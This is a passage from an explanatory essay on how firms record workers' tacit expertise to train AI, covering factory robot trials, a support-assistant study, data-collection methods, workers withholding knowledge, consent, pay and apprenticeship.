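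The test used real brackets in real factories, but the job was narrow. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) quotes Apptronik's chief executive as saying that the model first had a few weeks of extra training and that its performance fell only slightly on the real line. The same model did much worse on some other tasks. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (智东西, 2026) gives success rates of 93 per cent for closing a toolbox, 75 per cent for taking a hanging mug down and putting it on a table, and 52 per cent for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. Earlier models had never managed the toolbox or the dustpan, so this is a large improvement, but the 96 per cent clearly doesn't apply to factory work in general.

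凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, how long they lasted or how fast the line was moving. What counts as one success also matters. If the 96 per cent is for each bracket and errors are independent, a container of ten brackets would be entirely correct only 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 66 per cent of the time. If it is for each full container, one container in 25 would be wrong.

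In either case, somebody has to notice the mistake, find the right bracket and put it in before the container reaches the line. The recordings from head-mounted cameras showed that factory workers do a lot of this kind of work. The success rate doesn't include the time people spend on these corrections, so a factory manager would need to measure that time separately to find out how much work the robot saves.

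## Recording work that used to go unrecorded

Companies have begun to record work that used to go unrecorded, so that AI models can learn from it. The best-measured case is in customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 support agents at a firm that gave them an AI assistant. The assistant read their text chats with customers and suggested replies, which the agents could send, change or ignore. Its developers had trained it on the firm's earlier conversations, labeled to show which ones top performers had handled.

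The firm introduced the assistant in stages, so the economists could compare agents who had it with agents who didn't yet have it. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more issues per hour on average. This wasn't a randomised trial, and managers may have had reasons for choosing the first teams, but comparing agents with their own earlier work removes much of the bias this could cause.

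The gain differed widely between agents. The 2023 version of *Generative AI at Work* put it at 34 per cent for novice and low-skilled agents and found little effect on experienced, highly skilled ones. In the published version, the weaker agents became faster and gave better answers, while the best agents became slightly faster but gave slightly worse answers. Perhaps the best agents sometimes accepted a suggestion when their own answer would have been better.

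This would be expected if the assistant was passing on the best agents' habits. The weaker agents' messages also became more like those of the best agents. During software outages, agents who had used the assistant still did better than before they got it, so they had apparently learned from its suggestions. Some of the change may just be better English, since the assistant also made agents' writing more fluent. But better English alone wouldn't explain why the gains were largest for moderately rare problems, which an agent seldom sees but which appear often enough in the firm's records for a model to learn from.

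The firm had its best agents' conversations and knew how they had turned out, and the model learned from these records without anyone having to ask the agents what they did differently. This supports the machine-learning reply to Polanyi. The assistant is several years old, so a newer model could probably learn more from the same chats.

A support centre is also an unusually favourable place to record work. Nearly all the work passes through a single channel, which the firm was already recording, and agents handle the same sorts of problem repeatedly. The firm also knew how long each conversation took, whether it solved the problem and how satisfied the customer was. The clerk in the air-filter case has few of these advantages. Even if the clerk's firm had transcribed the phone call, it would have no record of the conversation in the warehouse, and nobody scores the clerk's decisions.

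### Four ways to collect it

In 2025 and 2026, AI developers and other firms tried to get similar data for many more kinds of work. The table applies their main methods to the clerk.

| Method | What it could capture | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Paying experts to write tasks and demonstrations | How a good clerk weighs a supplier's excuse | The fact that this buyer adds to orders by phone |
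| Recording screens and keystrokes | The clerk opening the supplier's contact page, or typing a note and deleting it | The phone call and the search of the shelves |
| Transcribing calls and meetings | What the supplier said | The search, and why the clerk believed the supplier |
| Video from a camera on the clerk's head | The search and the extra carton | The supplier's half of the call, and the clerk's reasons |

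The first method has become a large business. Mercor, a start-up that recruits experts for AI developers, pays more than 30,000 contractors over $4 million a day, according to New York Times figures cited in Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026). That averages about $130 per contractor. Mercor has advertised for a physicist who specialises in general relativity and a doctor with experience of primary care in Rwanda. Contractors in this business annotate proofs, mark up legal briefs and grade essays.

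Carolina Perez Sands, a speech and language pathologist who trained models in Portuguese and creative writing for Mercor, found that the models stopped needing her corrections within about a week. They may not have learned everything she knew, because she could only correct mistakes that came up in the tasks.

Other contractors work under conditions that probably make their judgements worse. One person who rated answers from Google's AI at first had 30 minutes to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words, and later had 15. A rater in a hurry is likely to judge an answer by whatever is easiest to check. Experts who write tasks also omit steps they take for granted, as the surgeons did.

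Mercor has also bought Deeptune, a start-up that builds imitations of workplace software such as Slack and Salesforce. Role-players use these imitations to act as the clients and employees of, say, an investment bank. Benchmarks such as GDPval leave out conversations between clients and employees, so the data could fill a gap. But a role-player who plays a difficult client has to guess what such a client would hide, and the invented bank has no history with its customers beyond what somebody wrote.

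A firm that uses its own experts and documents doesn't have to invent any of this. In *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Sarah O'Connor describes how the investment firm Bridgewater wanted a model to pick out the information in news stories and financial documents that might matter to its investors. Versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT got this right only about half the time, and better prompts didn't help. Bridgewater then had its experts help fine-tune a smaller, cheaper model, which was right about 85 per cent of the time.

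Bridgewater's explanation was that a prompt contains only the intuition an expert can put into words. Spangher and colleagues' results on short stories also suggest this. But the experts judged documents that the model could also read, so the method wouldn't help with a decision that depended on a phone call.

### Screens, conversations and cameras

In spring 2026, Meta told thousands of its US employees that software on their work computers would start recording mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes. Meta wanted to train its AI agents on real examples of how people work, according to Fast Company's *More than a third of workers say they’re hoarding expertise*.

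Keystroke recordings include the sentences people delete, which finished documents lack. If the clerk typed "probably a typing error" and then removed it, a recording would show a guess the clerk considered and dropped. But people never type most of the guesses they reject, and keystroke recordings, like task mining, miss phone calls.

Transcripts of conversations capture much more of the office work that now goes unrecorded. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* describes how meeting assistants such as Granola and Otter take notes that could later help train a model. A transcript would have recorded the kind of insight that models lacked in Maloo's tests, such as an experienced manager's remark that a consultant probably wants a second contract. But managers may save such remarks for after the meeting.

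Some doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the medical note. A full transcript would include the questions the doctor asked to rule out other diagnoses, which the finished note usually leaves out. The scribe wouldn't capture what the doctor felt when pressing on the patient's abdomen unless the doctor said it aloud. Trials of these scribes have mostly measured how much time doctors save and how burnt out they feel, so they don't show how much a model could learn from the recordings. If a clinic keeps only the finished note, a model can learn little more from it than from a note the doctor typed.

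Robot developers collect video from head-mounted cameras worn by people doing manual work. The video shows roughly what the worker sees, including the order of the movements and what the hands do. It doesn't record smells or how hard the hands press, though robots have learned some delicate tasks without a sense of force. A robot's hands also differ from a person's, so developers still have to work out which movements will transfer.

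### Workers who keep things back

All these methods need people to show what they know, and many people now have a reason to withhold it. According to a Fast Company headline, more than a third of workers were hoarding expertise because they feared being replaced by the AI agents they had to train. Michelle (2026), in *Employees Conceal Their Expertise To Ward Off AI Replacement*, also linked such behaviour to fears that companies would train AI on what workers know.

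The figure very probably comes from a survey for Adaptavist, a technology consultancy. According to Adaptavist's *'Quiet cracking' crisis*, the research firm Attest surveyed 4,000 knowledge workers in the US, Canada, the UK and Germany in August 2025. Human Resources Director's *Employees 'gatekeeping' knowledge amid AI-driven job insecurity* reports that 35 per cent were hoarding knowledge for fear of being replaced, and 38 per cent were reluctant to train colleagues in areas they saw as personal strengths.

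Those results support less than the headlines suggest. The survey took place months before Meta's programme began, and its respondents mostly described what they kept from colleagues. As far as the published results show, most had not been asked to train an AI agent. "Hoarding" could also range from refusing to answer a question to not volunteering a tip. Adaptavist sells help with the problems its survey describes. The survey is reasonable evidence that many office workers say they share less because they fear for their jobs, but it can't show how much they actually hide.

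Experiments give better evidence of how people react when they learn where their data might go. For *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) recruited 1,039 employed Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. Half watched a short video on how AI can do workplace tasks, which explained that developers can train it on records of employees' work. The others watched a similar video without this point. The first group was more likely to say they would refuse extra monitoring, document less of their work or decline to record a demonstration.

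Large majorities also said they knew things that weren't in their firm's documents or training materials. Over 80 per cent said this about dealing with clients and about managing projects.

In a later version with 971 participants, Cullen and colleagues offered people $10 for permission to use their survey answers. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 41 per cent of those who had learned about AI training refused, compared with 25 per cent of the others, so most people in both groups still accepted. Turning down real money is more convincing evidence than a stated intention. But survey answers aren't professional expertise, and an employee who refuses a manager risks much more than $10.

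Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, came closer to real work. In June and July 2026 they gave 61 professionals a simulated task from their own field, such as negotiating a discount or handling a private complaint about a manager. The participants explained their reasoning and answered questions from simulated colleagues. A model turned this material into a list of reusable knowledge, which the participants could correct. They then decided whether to let an organisation reuse it. The researchers had told some participants, chosen at random, that human professionals would use the material and others that AI systems would.

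Thirty of the 31 people in the first group agreed, compared with 23 of the 30 in the second. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its true size is very uncertain because the sample is small. Those who agreed to AI reuse released their conversations less often than their finished work or written reasoning. Several worried about sensitive information, or about a system applying their words out of context. If employees in real firms chose the same way, developers would get more of the material that is already fairly easy to obtain and fewer of the conversations they lack.

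Workers can also withhold what they know by handing over documents that look harmless. Caixin Global's *When employees leave, their AI clones carry on working* (2026) describes a Chinese tool called colleague.skill, which builds an AI imitation of a worker from the worker's files. Within a week of its going viral, somebody released anti-distillation.skill, which rewrites a document so that it reads well but no longer contains the real insights. The second tool got more than four million views, though that doesn't show how many people used it. A firm that trained a model on such documents might not notice, because the page count would look fine and only someone with the same expertise could tell that the advice was empty.

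Resistance doesn't always come from fear of replacement. Fortune (2026) reports a survey in which only 30 per cent of the workers who admitted to sabotaging their company's AI technology gave that reason.

### Taylor's stopwatches

Employers have tried to collect workers' unwritten knowledge before. In the early twentieth century, the engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor sent managers onto American factory floors with stopwatches and notebooks to record each step of each job. He wanted to replace what he called "rule-of-thumb or traditional knowledge" with written instructions. Managers then told workers what to do, how to do it and how long to take. Workers hated this, and some of the factories had strikes.

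Taylor's workers also held back by working slowly on purpose, which Taylor called "systematic soldiering". They expected that if managers learned how fast a job could go, the managers would demand that speed without paying more. Fast Company compares this with employees who now hide their expertise, and the motives look alike.

O'Connor thinks the comparison understates workers' power. A man with a stopwatch could time an unwilling worker, but in her view a firm that wants to train its own AI system needs employees to take an active part. That would give people with years of unwritten knowledge more bargaining power than they expect. Her view fits the cases of Bridgewater, whose experts had to supply judgements, and Ford, which rehired veteran engineers to improve its automated quality checks.

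It doesn't fit the support agents, because the firm already had their chats and the best agents contributed just by doing their jobs well. So experts' bargaining power depends on whether the firm can get what it needs from records it already has. As firms record more calls and screens, fewer workers will be in Bridgewater's position. An expert's bargaining power may also be brief if the models stop needing corrections as quickly as Perez Sands's did.

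### Does recording change the work?

People may work differently when they are being recorded. If the clerk knows that software transcribes every call and suspects that a manager reads the transcripts, the clerk might follow the manual more closely and save frank conversations for the car park. A model trained on the transcripts would learn an unusually formal version of accounts work, and its output might overstate how well the manual describes the job.

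Sundaresan (2026), in *Hivemind*, summarizes mixed findings on whether monitoring makes people share less of what they know. In a study of military officers, close monitoring by superiors reduced knowledge sharing because it damaged the officers' relationships with those superiors. A 2026 study found that people shared more when monitoring was meant to help them develop, and that monitoring meant to deter misconduct had no significant effect. Sundaresan hypothesizes that a central store where everyone's contributions are visible discourages people from contributing.

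The purpose of the recording therefore seems to matter at least as much as the recording itself, which may be another reason why the support centre worked well. Support staff have long been used to employers recording conversations for quality control, so the recordings probably show their ordinary behaviour, at least those made before anyone knew a model would learn from them. Firms that announce today that they are collecting data to train AI can't get recordings like that.

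Researchers could measure the effect of recording by recording some teams and not others, then comparing outcomes they can measure without the recordings, such as how many disputed invoices each team settles. They could also interview both groups about recent cases and check how many of the facts that settled those cases appear in the transcripts.

### Consent, privacy and pay

Most employees have little say in whether their employer records them. Cullen and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in which 75 per cent of US firms said they collected data by monitoring their workers. Of those firms, 90 per cent said workers couldn't opt out, which means about two-thirds of US firms collect such data without letting workers refuse. The survey didn't cover whether firms used the data to train AI.

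Recordings of conversations also include people who don't work for the firm. A supplier on the phone has not agreed to have the call used to train an accounts model, and a patient may tell a doctor things that nobody else should hear. Removing names helps, but often not enough. A transcript of a dispute over an unusual machine may identify the supplier to anyone in the trade, and removing the identifying details may also remove what a model could learn from the transcript.

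Song and colleagues' participants expected to share more with AI if they received credit and could control later use, for instance by correcting their contributions or withdrawing permission. Firms may find it hard to offer that control. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) follows a single correction through a support department. An AI assistant drafts an unsuitable reply, and a worker replaces it with an approved exception for a customer in hardship. The system logs both versions. A quality team saves the better one as an example for the assistant to look up. Engineers then use the pair as preference data to tune the model, and later build the tuned part into the next assistant.

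While a worker's correction sits in a log or a library of examples, the firm can find and delete it if somebody recorded who wrote it. Once the correction has altered the model's parameters, the firm can only retrain the model without it, which is expensive, or use approximate "unlearning" methods, which can damage other abilities and are hard to verify. A promise that workers can withdraw their knowledge at any time is therefore realistic only until training begins. Ekelhart and colleagues recommend labelling each contribution with its source when the worker makes it, and agreeing in advance on what a departing employee may take away.

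Pay is a separate problem. Mercor's contractors know they are selling their expertise and can turn down the rate, while employees receive their usual wage whether or not their work also trains a model. In the support centre, the top agents supplied the most valuable data but gained the least from the assistant, and they may have lost money if their bonuses depended on outperforming colleagues.

Seventy per cent of the workers who had seen Cullen and colleagues' video wanted the right to sell their own work data. The economists argue that this could backfire. Suppose two clerks know the same things, and their firm could build a system worth $100,000 from either one's recordings. If each clerk sells separately, neither can ask for much, because the firm needs only one of them to agree. In the economists' most extreme case, the workers get none of the gain. If the clerks bargain together, the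 firm can't build the system without their agreement, and if they had as much bargaining power as the firm, they would receive $50,000 between them.

In the same model, firms might want an agreement too, because workers who expect their recordings to weaken their position later will hold back now, which lowers today's output and makes the AI worse. Under some conditions, the firm would do better by promising not to train on their data at all. The model assumes that workers in a group have no conflicts with one another, but in practice the best clerk, whose recordings are worth more than the others', might prefer to negotiate alone.

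Workers also have to trust their employer's promises. In May 2026, a month after news broke of its keystroke programme, Meta laid off 8,000 people and gave AI as the reason. A month is too short for Meta to have used the captured data to replace them, but the timing is unlikely to have reassured the remaining staff.

### Where the next experts come from

Recording experts at work requires a supply of experts. In most trades, people become experts by working for years beside someone better, and AI may change who gets to do that. In Ide's model, novices end up as skilled as the expert they worked beside, so it matters who works with whom.

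Suppose two experts, with skills of 100 and 60, each train two novices to their own level. The next generation's skills will be 100, 100, 60 and 60, an average of 80. Then a machine takes over some of the routine work, and each expert needs only one novice. The other two novices find jobs with a third expert, whose skill is 40 and who couldn't previously afford to hire anyone. All four novices still have jobs, and total output rises because the machine is productive and the third expert is now at work. But the next generation's skills will be 100, 60, 40 and 40, an average of 60.

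In this example, the model predicts that unwritten knowledge will spread more slowly, because fewer people learn from the best. It won't disappear, because the best expert's skill survives. Novices would pay to keep their places with the top expert, but they have no savings and can't borrow against their future earnings. The most they can offer is to work for free, and machines have made their work less valuable.

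Automation can also let more people learn from the top expert, if it saves her so much supervision that she can run four projects instead of one, with a novice on each. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI looks more like displacement, since young people's employment has weakened in occupations exposed to it. But Ide also thinks direct evidence of who now works with whom is scarce. Reports that some graduates are taking jobs at smaller, less prestigious firms are anecdotal.

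The support agents' experience suggests another way to pass on unwritten skill, which the model doesn't include. Novices learned from the best agents' habits through an assistant, without sitting next to them, and one assistant could serve thousands of novices at once. If this works in other jobs, losing a place beside a good mentor would matter less. But the assistant passes on only what appears in the chats, and a novice surgeon or negotiator may need much more.

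An assistant could also reduce its own supply of new expertise. If every agent sends the suggested reply, next year's chats will mostly contain replies the assistant could already produce, with few new solutions to learn from when the product changes. A firm could guard against this by having some of its best agents work without suggestions for part of the week and paying them extra for those recordings.
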